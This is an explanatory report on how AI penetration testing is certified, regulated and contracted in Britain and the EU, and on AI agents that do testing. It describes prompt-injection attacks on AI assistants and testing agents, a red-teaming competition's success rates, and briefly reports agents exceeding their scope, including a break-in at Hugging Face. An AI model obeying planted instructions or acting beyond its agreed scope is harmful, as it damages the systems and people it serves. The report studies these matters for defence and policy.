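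In November 2024, NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced a list of approved exams for testers with professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for the whole cybersecurity workforce. Assessors for these titles consider ethical conduct and continued learning as well as technical skill, according to Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*. Testers still need a current technical certificate alongside the title. CREST's examples are a general certificate for team members and specialist certificates in infrastructure and applications for team leaders. A hospital could therefore hire a qualified CHECK team to test its alert assistant even if nobody on the team had ever attacked a language model.

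| What buyers rely on | Conventional penetration testing | AI penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | CREST and several other issuers | A few new certificates from training companies |
| Code of conduct | CREST's code and the Cyber Security Council's titles | A British code for AI assurance in general, still in preparation |
| Complaints | CREST hears complaints about its members | No dedicated procedure, though CREST members still answer to CREST |
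| Outside review of reports | The NCSC reviews CHECK reports | Only where the test falls under CHECK |
| Steady buyers | PCI DSS and CHECK | Laws that require testing but don't name this kind, plus cautious customers |

### Four kinds of knowledge

Few people have all four kinds of knowledge needed to test the alert assistant properly: application security, machine learning, statistics and the work the assistant does.

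An application security specialist will notice that the assistant's service account can delete tickets as well as close them. A machine-learning specialist may know how to calculate an attack on an open model and try it on the closed model the assistant uses. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that sells AI penetration tests, says these tests require knowledge of machine learning and model logic that tests of networks or servers don't.

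Statistics is the easiest of the four to overlook, because an attack can succeed without any. But someone has to notice when repeated attempts aren't independent, or the customer may get a reassuring number that means very little. The team also needs someone who knows the field where the system is used. A former security analyst can judge whether a colleague would have caught the assistant's mistake anyway, and a recruiter can say how many points a hidden line must add to a CV's score before another applicant loses an interview.

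A team can divide these skills among its members, so a customer should ask about the whole team, not just the member with the most credentials. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Alan Turing Institute researched the related job of AI auditor and found that firms mostly train their own staff, and that existing courses were expensive and of limited practical use.

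### What the new certificates examine

OffSec, which issues the well-known OSCP certificate in conventional penetration testing, now offers one for AI. The course starts at $1,749 and contains 50 to 100 hours of material, according to OffSec's *AI-300*. It covers attacks on language models, groups of agents, systems that look up documents before they answer, and the infrastructure they run on. Candidates then have 24 hours to attack AI systems in a practical exam.

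That is a serious exam, and it tests the right sort of thing, since candidates have to break in and not just recognise the name of an attack. But OffSec's launch announcement, *Introducing OSAI* (2026), calls the certificate "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding", which is a lot to expect from a one-day exam. OffSec opened the first exam slots for 15 July 2026, so nobody has held the certificate for five months yet.

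The AIRTA+ certificate covers a narrower subject, generative AI, for a wider audience. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* offers it to product managers and developers as well as security specialists. The exam tests whether they can find weaknesses in generative AI systems and defend against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The certificate would suit someone who builds chatbots and wants to know how people will attack them. A company that needs a fraud detector or a face-recognition lock tested would have to look for other evidence of a tester's skill.

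EC-Council's COASP also covers what follows an attack, including forensics and incident response. Securium Academy's *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300)*, a comparison from a training company, lists COASP as aligned with MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's framework. Alignment shows that a syllabus mentions the right attacks, but a candidate who can name every attack in ATLAS may still be poor at carrying them out.

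A certificate like OffSec's is good evidence that its holder can attack an unfamiliar AI system, but weaker evidence that their test report will support a decision about risk. A short exam can't easily test whether someone can measure an attack's success rate when it is low, which may take hundreds of runs, or whether they understand how a hospital works.

Testing firms already use these names to sell their services. IoT Insider reports that Outpost24 advertises AI tests that draw on "more than five years of CREST-certified expertise" and follow OffSec's AI-300 methodology. Some of those five years came before Simon Willison named prompt injection, and AI-300 is a training course that leads to a certificate for individuals. The testers may well be excellent, but a buyer would do better to ask how many of them have passed the exam, which AI systems they have attacked, and whether they can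 show a redacted report.

### Britain's plan for a profession

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is the British government's attempt to answer these questions. AI assurance means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so it includes penetration tests as well as work such as bias audits and governance reviews. DSIT counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024.

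DSIT found four problems. The quality of the services was unclear because none of the existing certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Firms struggled to hire people with the right mix of skills. Customers were often reluctant to share information about their systems. Developers and outside experts had few places to work on new methods together. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

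DSIT weighed three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What gets the mark | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Firms can show that they employ qualified people | It needs courses and qualifications that are still missing |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Services become more consistent between firms | It is slow and expensive, and hard to update |
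| Accreditation | A firm | Customers get a recognised mark of competence | There are too few standards to assess firms against |

It chose to start with people, though it thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature. Its main worry about certifying methods was that a certificate could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. It also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms gave up because of the cost.

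Certifying people first makes sense for attack testing, because results depend heavily on the attackers' skill, as CAISI's January 2025 evaluation showed. But certifying people won't make their numbers comparable, because two registered professionals could still count successes differently. Certifying the testing method would address that more directly.

### A consortium without a department

In June 2026, the government announced a consortium to build the AI assurance profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it for an initial year. The consortium's tasks include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a guide to the information that assurance firms need from their customers. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, people will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register.

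BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI and grow UK* lists the consortium's founding members, including UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. None of those listed is a penetration testing body. Testers may be represented among the observers or in the industry group that advises the consortium, and the skills workstream will consider existing cybersecurity frameworks. But there is still a clear risk that the framework will cover auditing skills in detail and attacking skills only briefly. Customers might then assume that anyone on the register can do both jobs.

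In July a new prime minister abolished DSIT. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was waiting for official confirmation of where the consortium would sit. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigned AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but didn't mention AI assurance. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced the consortium, remained responsible for AI and gained the right to attend cabinet.

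techUK's *One year on* reports that by late September the code, the skills framework and the information guide were under way, but the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The roadmap had promised that an £11 million innovation fund would open in spring 2026, but techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make assurance firms' claims easier to compare.

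That same month, BCS's deputy president told a Scottish technology conference that the AI industry needed to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). At the end of November, techUK published *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), which treats accountability and skills as things the country still has to build.

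Nobody knows how big the profession will become, which may make it hard for training companies to decide whether to write courses. The government estimates that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly 19 times its 2024 size. BCS's announcement of the consortium repeats that figure, but in the same announcement techUK's Sue Daley speaks of sixfold growth over the next decade.

### What an accredited auditor can vouch for

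ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for another group of checkers, the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. When BSI (2025) announced the standard's publication, it cited a survey in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them.

An accreditation body such as UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the company uses its own process to check the alert assistant. BSI was the first certifier to be accredited by both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart, RvA, to check such management systems.

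The certifier's auditors need to understand AI well enough to recognise poor evidence, but attacking the assistant isn't part of their job, so they don't need to be able to hijack a model. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 therefore doesn't show a buyer that the auditor is competent to run a penetration test.

BSI also assesses AI products. In October 2026 it launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). Customers who have adapted a language model can have BSI independently test its quality, safety and fitness for purpose. BSI's accreditation for biometrics covers remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by physical or behavioural traits.

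These schemes come closer to a penetration test because an assessor examines the product itself. But BSI describes its language-model scheme in terms of measurable criteria, and its more general service in terms of fairness, robustness and reliability. It could meet either description without using skilled attackers, since an assessor doesn't need them to measure, for example, robustness to blurry photographs. The biometric assessments come closest, because they check a product against the EU AI Act, whose Article 15 covers deliberate attacks. An assessor would need some competence in attacks to judge the maker's evidence, though not necessarily enough to produce its own.

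The closest thing to an attack test on BSI's list is a certification for AI agents that includes independent security testing. It comes from AIUC, a company that also arranges insurance for AI agents. A buyer should ask who carries out the tests and what they have attacked before.

### When the customer pays the tester

The owner of the alert assistant chooses the testers, pays them, helps set the objectives and decides whether to hire them again. Testers who find too many problems may lose the next contract. If they also sell repairs, though, they have a reason to exaggerate every finding.

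Accountants have long faced the question of who checks the checkers. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, welcomed the roadmap's focus on independence, competence and ethics. ICAEW suggested that AI assurance firms could use ISAE 3000, an existing international assurance standard, but acknowledged disagreement about whether this would be enough. Accountants who do poor work may have to answer to a regulator as well as to their clients, whereas no regulator has a comparable role for AI testers. In 2023 Britain's accounting regulator fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed. The fine didn't help Carillion's suppliers, but it gave other auditors a reason to be careful.

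The CHECK scheme offers a cheaper but partial way to check testers. The NCSC reviews testers' reports, so a firm knows that someone with technical knowledge and no interest in pleasing the customer may read its work. The scheme's standard now also requires neutral language in reports. A private customer could get a similar check by paying a second firm to review a sample of the first firm's transcripts, which would cost much less than a second test.

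Insurers might also help check the testers. According to techUK, some already consider assurance evidence when they decide on cover. An insurer that will have to pay for a break-in has a good reason to reject a test that makes a system look more secure than it is. It would need staff who can recognise such a test, though, and they are already scarce.

BSI is in a slightly awkward position because it is helping to write the skills framework for a market in which it sells assessments. This is hard to avoid, since standards work usually depends on the industry's expertise. It would be less worrying if the consortium also had a founding member that buys assurance or represents people assessed by AI systems.

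### Who answers for a missed weakness

If the testers find nothing and an intruder later uses planted text to hide a break-in, the owner may want the testing firm to pay. Under English law, a firm normally has to use reasonable care and skill, but it doesn't guarantee to find everything, and its contract usually limits what it would owe.

With a conventional flaw the argument can be fairly simple. If a tester missed a well-known SQL injection in a form that was within the scope, another expert can say that a competent person would have found it. AI makes this harder, because a competent tester can try the right attack and still see it fail. Suppose a planted text works once in every 200 attempts on average, and the testers try it 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they never see it succeed is:

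0.995^300 ≈ 0.22

More than a fifth of careful tests would therefore miss it. The owner would have to show that the firm tried too few attacks, or the wrong ones, and there is no agreed standard for either. A professional code could set one. It would expose careless firms to more claims and help careful firms defend themselves, if they had kept a record of each run.

A contract also does little for people who are not party to it. For example, applicants who lost interviews to someone who cheated CV-screening software did not hire the software's tester, and will probably never learn that it was tested.

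### How high to set the bar, and how soon

The case for delaying formal schemes is that the subject keeps changing. OffSec's first candidates sat their exam in July, and by November NIST had issued a new draft list of attacks that focuses on agents. Work on formal schemes is continuing anyway. Draft ISO/IEC 42007 (2026) gives guidance on designing schemes to assess AI systems, and its public enquiry in Germany closed on 3 November.

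The argument against waiting is that it benefits bad testers. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, observes that scandals helped bring about reform in the sustainability sector and argues that AI shouldn't wait for its own. More than three years later, the code of ethics still isn't finished.

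Some parts of the job change slowly enough to standardise now, such as agreeing the scope, defining success in advance and keeping records. Attacks change faster, so they belong in an exam that the issuer updates often and that testers have to retake. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) includes codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices in its account of professionalisation, so work on these can start before the exam is perfect.

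Strict requirements can also keep out good testers, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned that they could exclude start-ups with better methods. A firm of three machine-learning researchers might manage $1,749 each for a course, but not a year-long certification of its methods. CHECK would be harder still, because the firm would need a team leader with a senior security title and past reports to show. CHECK also involves security clearance, which usually requires several years of residence in Britain and so rules out many recently arrived researchers. DORA's requirement of five references creates a similar problem for new testing firms in finance.

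Independent researchers are even less likely to qualify, though outsiders can find important flaws, as Riley Goodside did with prompt injection. A customer who wants an accountable test of a hospital system has good reason to ask for credentials, clearance and insurance. But if a regulator or an insurer counts only findings from registered professionals, companies will find it easier to ignore an outsider who emails them a working attack.

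## What changes when AI does the testing?

An outsider who emails a company a working attack may have used an AI agent to find it, and a registered professional may use one too. Anyone who uses an agent this way is doing AI-enabled penetration testing. A company with a duty to test has to work out whether such a test counts toward that duty and what to ask the firm that ran it.

### What testing firms hand over

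CREST published two studies of the testing industry in 2026. The March study surveyed 62 firms in 19 countries. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that 69% used AI in their penetration testing and 76% had increased their use of AI over the year. Because the second figure is higher, it presumably includes AI use in other work. Some news reports describe the 69% as use in "daily service delivery", which sounds like heavier use than Jones describes.

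Testing firms use AI mostly for desk work. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of firms used AI to write reports and 44% used it to scan for flaws and list the machines on a network. Only 9% used autonomous agents, which is five or six firms if all 62 answered. At a CREST roundtable in Abu Dhabi, some firms said AI had cut their preparation and reporting from weeks to days. They were warier of using it for the attacks themselves, on live systems, or in reports that a client would rely on heavily, and one participant described their own role as the AI's guard rail.

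For its November study of threat-led testing, CREST surveyed 26 providers and held two roundtables (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*). Of these providers, 21 (81%) had moved beyond experimenting with AI. They used it mostly for reporting, followed by reconnaissance. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question on autonomy let AI carry out testing on its own, while one commercial provider did.

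Both samples are small, and a firm that uses AI carelessly has little reason to tell its accreditation body. The figures probably reflect what respectable firms admit to better than they reflect the whole market.

### CREST's accreditation

CREST published nine principles in March, on matters such as human oversight, record-keeping and client data. In June it launched a charter that firms could sign to commit to them. Simpson (2026), in *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*, announced about 60 signatories, and the number passed 100 by late August. CREST described its approach as self-regulation and hoped the charter would make "regulation less necessary", according to Poireault (2026), in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*.

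On 28 July CREST opened applications for an optional accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing. Assessors look at six areas. In *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, Kucinic describes them from an accredited firm's point of view. The firm must define where AI fits into its method, keep AI inside the agreed scope, protect client data, and control any attack code that AI writes. Qualified testers must confirm each finding and its severity, and an expert must review the report. The accreditation excludes fully autonomous attacks.

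CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that CREST can enforce these requirements through its existing complaints and disciplinary procedures (*New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, 2026). That gives clients somewhere to complain, which the charter alone did not.

*CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ten firms had the accreditation by 3 September, after only five weeks. Kucinic, whose firm was one of the ten, writes that it changed how it documented its work but not how it tested. The accreditation may therefore show buyers which firms already had decent habits without improving any firm's habits.

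It also doesn't show that a firm can test an AI system, since a firm could hold it without ever having attacked a chatbot. CREST launched a separate accreditation for that skill on 25 August. The new accreditation assesses a firm's expertise and methods for testing systems built on generative AI and language models (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The names are easy to confuse, so a buyer should check which accreditation a firm means when it advertises "CREST-accredited AI penetration testing".

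| CREST document | Who follows it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Charter and principles | Firms that sign | A public promise to use AI responsibly |
| Responsible AI Use (Domain 7) | All accredited firms, according to Kucinic | How the firm governs AI that could affect clients |
| AI-Enabled Penetration Testing (Annex B) | Firms that apply | How its testers use AI during a test |
| Security Testing of AI | Firms that apply | Whether it is competent to test AI systems |

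### A test every week

An autonomous testing agent consists of a language model that decides what to try and ordinary software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands and returns the results. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an agent called ARTEMIS. Like a human tester, it scans a network, picks a target, probes it, tries to exploit it and starts again. But when a scan turns up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately launches a sub-agent to investigate, so it can follow several leads at once.

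The cheaper of two versions of the agent cost $18.21 an hour in model fees, or $291 for a run of about 16 hours. A weekly run would cost about $15,000 a year, while an American penetration tester earns an average salary of about $125,000. Weekly runs could cover the roughly 51 versions a year that go untested when a company changes its alert assistant every week but tests it only once a year. An agent could also make the thousands of attempts needed to confirm that an attack success rate is low, provided it varied them enough.

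But somebody has to check the results, and the agent produced more false alarms than the professionals did. To use invented figures, suppose each weekly run yields ten reports that take two hours each to check. That is 1,040 hours a year, or half a tester's working time, and at the average salary it costs about four times as much as the model. Jones also warns that greater efficiency doesn't directly lower prices, because firms have to pay for developers, validation and review. Many firms use the time they save to test more thoroughly.

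### What the agent missed, and what it made up

In a November 2026 experiment, *Beyond Automation* compared testers who had a language model with testers who didn't. Those with the model scored 66 on average, and those without it scored 27. An autonomous agent working alone scored 76, which might lead a buyer to question paying for a human tester.

The best individual score, however, was 158, by a person working without AI. As a group, the testers with AI found 104 distinct flaws, but they missed some of the 62 found by the testers without it. A buyer who replaced every human test with an automated one would probably find more flaws overall but miss some that people used to catch. It makes sense to run automated tests often and human tests occasionally, and to tell the human testers what the agent has already covered.

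Agents may also behave differently each time, which is why *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) examined 400 runs against the same target. If an agent has no critical findings this week, the system may have improved, or the agent may have taken a different route or failed to get past the login page. The test report should therefore list what the agent attacked, which model it used, and what it never reached.

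False findings have already done damage. The maintainers of cURL, a free networking tool used by billions of devices, used to find about 15% of security reports valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% as people sent in AI-generated reports, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts this history and adds that the reports have since improved so much that cURL's founder spends hours a day on good ones. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 21 a month in 2025, and credited Anthropic's Mythos model for many of them.

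AI is inventing findings less often, but a large number of real findings is also a burden. *AI pentesting in 2026*, a June survey of 158 practitioners by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com, found that only about a fifth had a process for sorting large volumes of AI-generated findings. If a company tests weekly but fixes flaws yearly, the extra testing mostly adds to its backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Keeping the agent inside the scope

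Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from older hacking tools because it is hard to predict what an agent will do, what harm it could cause, and who will be able to use it. Earlier tools raised only one of these problems at a time. Metasploit, for example, gave many more people access to working exploits, but the operator still chose the target. They conclude that agents are "indeterminate in scope and capabilities".

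This claim seems right about capabilities but too strong about scope, because it confuses what an agent will try with what it can reach. A firewall that only lets the agent connect to the customer's test servers works even if no one can predict the model's next command. Barriers can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. That is a good reason to test the barrier before testing the customer's systems, but a fixed scope is still possible.

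A more awkward problem is that the testing agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website with hidden instructions for any agent scanning it to attack someone else. The risk is greater in tests of AI systems, because the transcripts are full of hostile instructions and an agent that reads them to judge the results may obey one.

The paper's main remedy is for people to supervise agents everywhere except in sealed test environments, and for governments to make this compulsory for regulated companies through laws such as DORA. But it warns that people tend to approve whatever a machine suggests and lose the skill to spot its mistakes. If so, compulsory approval will often add delay without much safety. CREST's November study found that the delay matters in threat-led tests, because defenders may look better than they are when the attacker keeps pausing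 for permission.

It would make more sense to block destructive commands in software, save human approval for the few steps that could do serious harm, and let the rest run. OWASP has drafted a standard for autonomous testing platforms along these lines, with 173 requirements. The 72 in the lowest tier together require the platform to stay in scope, keep an audit trail and have a stop button that works immediately. The standard is only at version 0.1.0, and vendors can assess themselves, so buyers should ask for the evidence behind any claim to meet it.

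### Who pays, and where the data went

Suppose an agent testing a hospital's alert assistant closes a hundred real tickets. The testing firm could blame the agent's maker, the maker could blame the model's developer, and the developer could point out that the hospital approved the test's scope.

Happe and colleagues draw on two ideas about responsibility. The first, from the law on people who act for others, is that whoever delegates a task stays responsible for what the delegate might foreseeably do. The second is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal that everyone who contributed to an outcome is, by default, fully responsible for it. Floridi's proposal may be good ethics, but it would work poorly in a contract, because the hospital needs to know who must pay if something goes wrong. The delegation rule at least points to the testing firm as the responsible party.

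They then imagine that a maker builds an agent with good safeguards and somebody later swaps in a stronger model that gets around them. They suggest it would be unfair to blame the maker for something nobody could have foreseen. That is true when nobody could have foreseen it, but the excuse should cover very few cases. Anyone who sells such a tool in 2026 knows that stronger models are coming and can restrict it to models they have tested. The testing firm can also refuse to change models halfway through a job.

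The Cloud Security Alliance advises buyers to make sure the contract and the insurance explicitly cover the AI's autonomous actions. Otherwise, a buyer may discover after an accident that the insurance policy was written only for human testers.

The contract needs a separate clause on data, because testers handle passwords, source code and descriptions of working attacks, and an AI tool may send all of it to a model provider in another country. In the November study, 92% of firms thought that sending client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval. Under CREST's principles, firms should tell clients whether their data may be used to train a model or leave an agreed jurisdiction. Packetlabs, Kucinic's firm, says it won't use AI where it can't keep the processing in the client's region. Clients can also ask Packetlabs for a test without AI, but it then has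 to quote a new price.

### What the AI Act does about testing agents

Happe and colleagues think the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems limits the use of AI for social engineering in penetration tests, and that its rules for high-risk systems strengthen the case for human oversight.

Both readings look too broad. The ban covers manipulation that causes serious harm. An agreed phishing exercise would rarely do that, though one that used a cloned voice of an employee's frightened child might. Penetration testing isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so most testing agents won't be subject to the Act's oversight rules, even when the system they attack is.

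The paper also discusses exemptions for scientific research and for work done before a product reaches the market. These help a university or a company still developing an agent. They wouldn't cover a firm that charges clients to run a finished one, but if the agent isn't high-risk, the firm has few obligations to be exempted from. That leaves financial law, contracts and accreditation as the more practical ways to control how testers use AI.

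### Can a machine be the tester?

Many rules require a test by somebody qualified, independent or both. Whether an agent can do the job depends on the wording.

| Rule | What it requires of the tester | Could an agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | No stated qualification, but responsible people must sign the test reports | The testing perhaps, but not the signature |
| PCI DSS, for card payments | Qualified and independent | Doubtful, unless a qualified person runs it |
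| DORA, yearly tests | Independent, though employees are allowed | Arguable for scans, if independent staff run them |
| DORA, threat-led tests with an external team | A manager with five years' experience, two more testers, references | No |
| CHECK, for British public bodies | A qualified team leader and security-cleared staff | No |

The payment card rule is the most likely to cause arguments. Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing* stresses that the tester doesn't have to be one of the card industry's own approved assessors. This allows many kinds of tester, but a good benchmark score is weak grounds for calling software "qualified". The safer reading is that a qualified person can use an agent, check its work and take responsibility for the result. CREST takes a similar approach when it accredits firms. According to its *Our Accreditation Standards*, it doesn't require individuals to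 hold CREST certificates, but it does check that the firm has enough competent people.

How independent an automated test is depends largely on who chooses the agent's targets, sets its time limit and decides which findings reach the report. If the developers of the alert assistant do all that, the test is no more independent than one they did by hand, even though the agent has no career or friendships to protect. If the assistant and the agent use the same underlying model, the agent could also miss tricks that fool the assistant. A company that wants to call an automated test independent should give control of the agent to someone outside the development team, and have that person keep the full logs.

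Rules that require experienced people also depend on a supply of them. Happe and colleagues worry that AI is taking over the scanning and sorting that junior testers learn from. A firm that stops training juniors in 2026 may struggle in 2031 to find the experienced manager that DORA's threat-led tests require. The paper suggests that governments fund other ways to train juniors, since a firm has little reason to pay to train people who may leave for a competitor.

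## Does required testing make AI systems more secure?

Requiring companies to test their AI systems, with human testers or AI agents, improves security only if the tests find weaknesses, the companies fix them, and the requirement leads to more finding and fixing than companies would have done anyway. The evidence is strongest for the first condition and weakest for the third.

### Testers find weaknesses in every agent

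From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 models. The agents had simulated tools and rules to follow, such as not showing one patient another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to break its rules for every type of behaviour the organisers had chosen. Instructions planted in material that the agent read worked in about 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks typed into the chat.

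The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Each model failed on between 20% and 60% of the tasks when given one attack per task, and most failed on nearly all of them when given ten.

In Gray Swan's later competition, against newer models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded overall, compared with about 3.4% in 2025. But the scenarios were different, and attackers in the later one usually had to hide what they had done, so comparing the two rates can't show whether agents became safer.

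In the later competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. The rise should have slowed if participants had been running out of weaknesses. Some successes were near-copies of one another, but there was little sign that a few thousand more attempts would have found no more weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see far more than a real attacker usually can. They also warn that even low rates matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 emails a day and one in a thousand contains an attack. An attack would succeed about once every 100 days at a success rate of 0.5%, and about once every six days at 8.5%.

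A company can't avoid the problem just by buying a more capable model. Both competitions found only a weak link between a model's scores on a hard science test and its resistance to attack.

### Nobody knows how many they miss

A competition shows that weaknesses exist, but not how many the participants missed. One way to estimate this is to have two teams test the same system separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it found half of all the flaws, which would make 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

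Automated testing can cover more cases. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, expensive and hard to repeat often, and says that people can be inconsistent and overlook some types of attack. It cites ASTRAL, a tool that writes new test questions automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of questions did.

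That comparison supports generating new tests over reusing old ones, but it doesn't show that software beats skilled people. Expert red teamers produced the strongest attacks in CAISI's agent-hijacking evaluation. The review was written by employees of Infosys, an IT company that sells AI services, but it doesn't argue for removing people from the process. It cites Microsoft's red teaming of 100 generative AI products, where Microsoft also found that automation increased coverage and that human oversight remained indispensable.

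### Companies fix fewer AI flaws than ordinary ones

The most detailed figures on repairs come from Cobalt, a firm that sells penetration tests. Cobalt has an interest in showing that AI systems have many serious flaws, and its customers may not be typical. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests over five years and a survey of 450 security staff. The report calls the analysis independent, but Cobalt was a partner in the project and its testers rated the severity of each finding.

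In AI and language-model systems, 32% of findings were rated high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers also fixed a smaller share of the serious findings in these systems, although that share has risen.

| Cobalt's figures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Typical time to fix them | 19 days | 36 days |
| Fix rate for comparison | 69% of serious findings across all tests | 77% for APIs |

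Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* says that for every serious AI flaw a company fixes, two remain open. By its own figures, the number is closer to 1.6. That is still a poor result, but Cobalt sells penetration testing, so readers have good reason to check its arithmetic.

The slower repairs may be good news. The average covers only flaws that somebody fixed, so a company that deals with the easy ones and ignores the rest looks quick. In 2025, according to Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, serious language-model flaws had both the lowest fix rate and the fastest fixes. If companies have since begun to tackle harder problems, both the share fixed and the time taken would rise. (One of Cobalt's articles calls the 19 days a mean and the other a median, so the size of the increase is uncertain.)

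The differences between companies are larger than the change from year to year. Cyentia reports that the best teams fix half of their high-risk findings of all kinds within ten days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. Both groups start with about the same share of serious findings, so the difference comes from what they do after the test.

### When there is nothing to patch

The owner of the alert assistant can't patch it to stop it from following planted instructions, and can't retrain the model because it belongs to a supplier. The supplier can train the model to resist known attacks, but that only makes failure less likely.

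Changing suppliers may not solve the problem either. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. They therefore recommend building safeguards into the system around the model to restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that decides what happens next.

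The owner of the alert assistant could do this by splitting the job between a model and ordinary software. The model reads the alert and the related web pages but has no tools, and it can return only a severity level from one to four. The software applies fixed rules to that number. A planted instruction such as "close this ticket" then has no effect, because the model can't close tickets and the software receives only the number.

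An attacker can still try to lower a score from four to one, so an analyst should confirm low scores on important systems. Restricting the model to returning a number also makes the assistant less useful, because it can't write a summary. Owners may resist a fix that removes the feature they bought, which could be one reason so many AI findings stay open.

A company can deal with a risk by preventing a model's weakness from causing harm, without fixing the weakness itself. A testing firm's records might still show the finding as unresolved, which makes fix rates harder to interpret. Reporting whether the original attack can still cause the original harm would be more informative.

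### Would a rule change anything?

In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 95% of firms said they had run a penetration test on their generative AI applications in the past year, according to BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025). Firms that answer a testing company's survey probably test more than most. But if the share among all firms is close to that, requiring tests would add little, and it would help more to require firms to fix the problems the tests find. DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, requires both.

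Cyentia's report offers indirect evidence about rules. Companies that run security testing as a continuous programme are 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as companies that test for compliance or only occasionally. Companies with continuous programmes may simply have more money and better managers, so the gap is weak evidence that compulsory testing produces box-ticking. Cobalt also benefits if customers test continuously. The comparison leaves out the most important group, companies that would not test at all without a rule. Such a company may fix its flaws slowly and still be more secure than if it had never tested.

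The payment card and banking industries have had compulsory testing for longer. Evidence from them should apply to AI on questions of money and management, such as whether companies choose lenient testers or leave reported flaws unfixed. It would apply less well to whether repairs last, because a chatbot's flaws may have no permanent fix.

Measuring the effect is difficult even in those industries. The card companies' rule covers so many businesses that it is hard to find similar ones not subject to it. The compliance records of breached companies can also mislead, because investigators who search a company after a theft often find some lapse. This makes the rule look protective even if the lapse had nothing to do with the theft. DORA's attestations don't record how well a bank did in its test.

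Nobody can measure the effect of the EU AI Act's testing requirement for high-risk systems yet, because it hasn't taken effect. The Act's adversarial testing requirement for the largest models has applied since August 2025, but it covers few companies, and there is no obvious group to compare them with. Several of them had also already promised the White House that they would do such testing.

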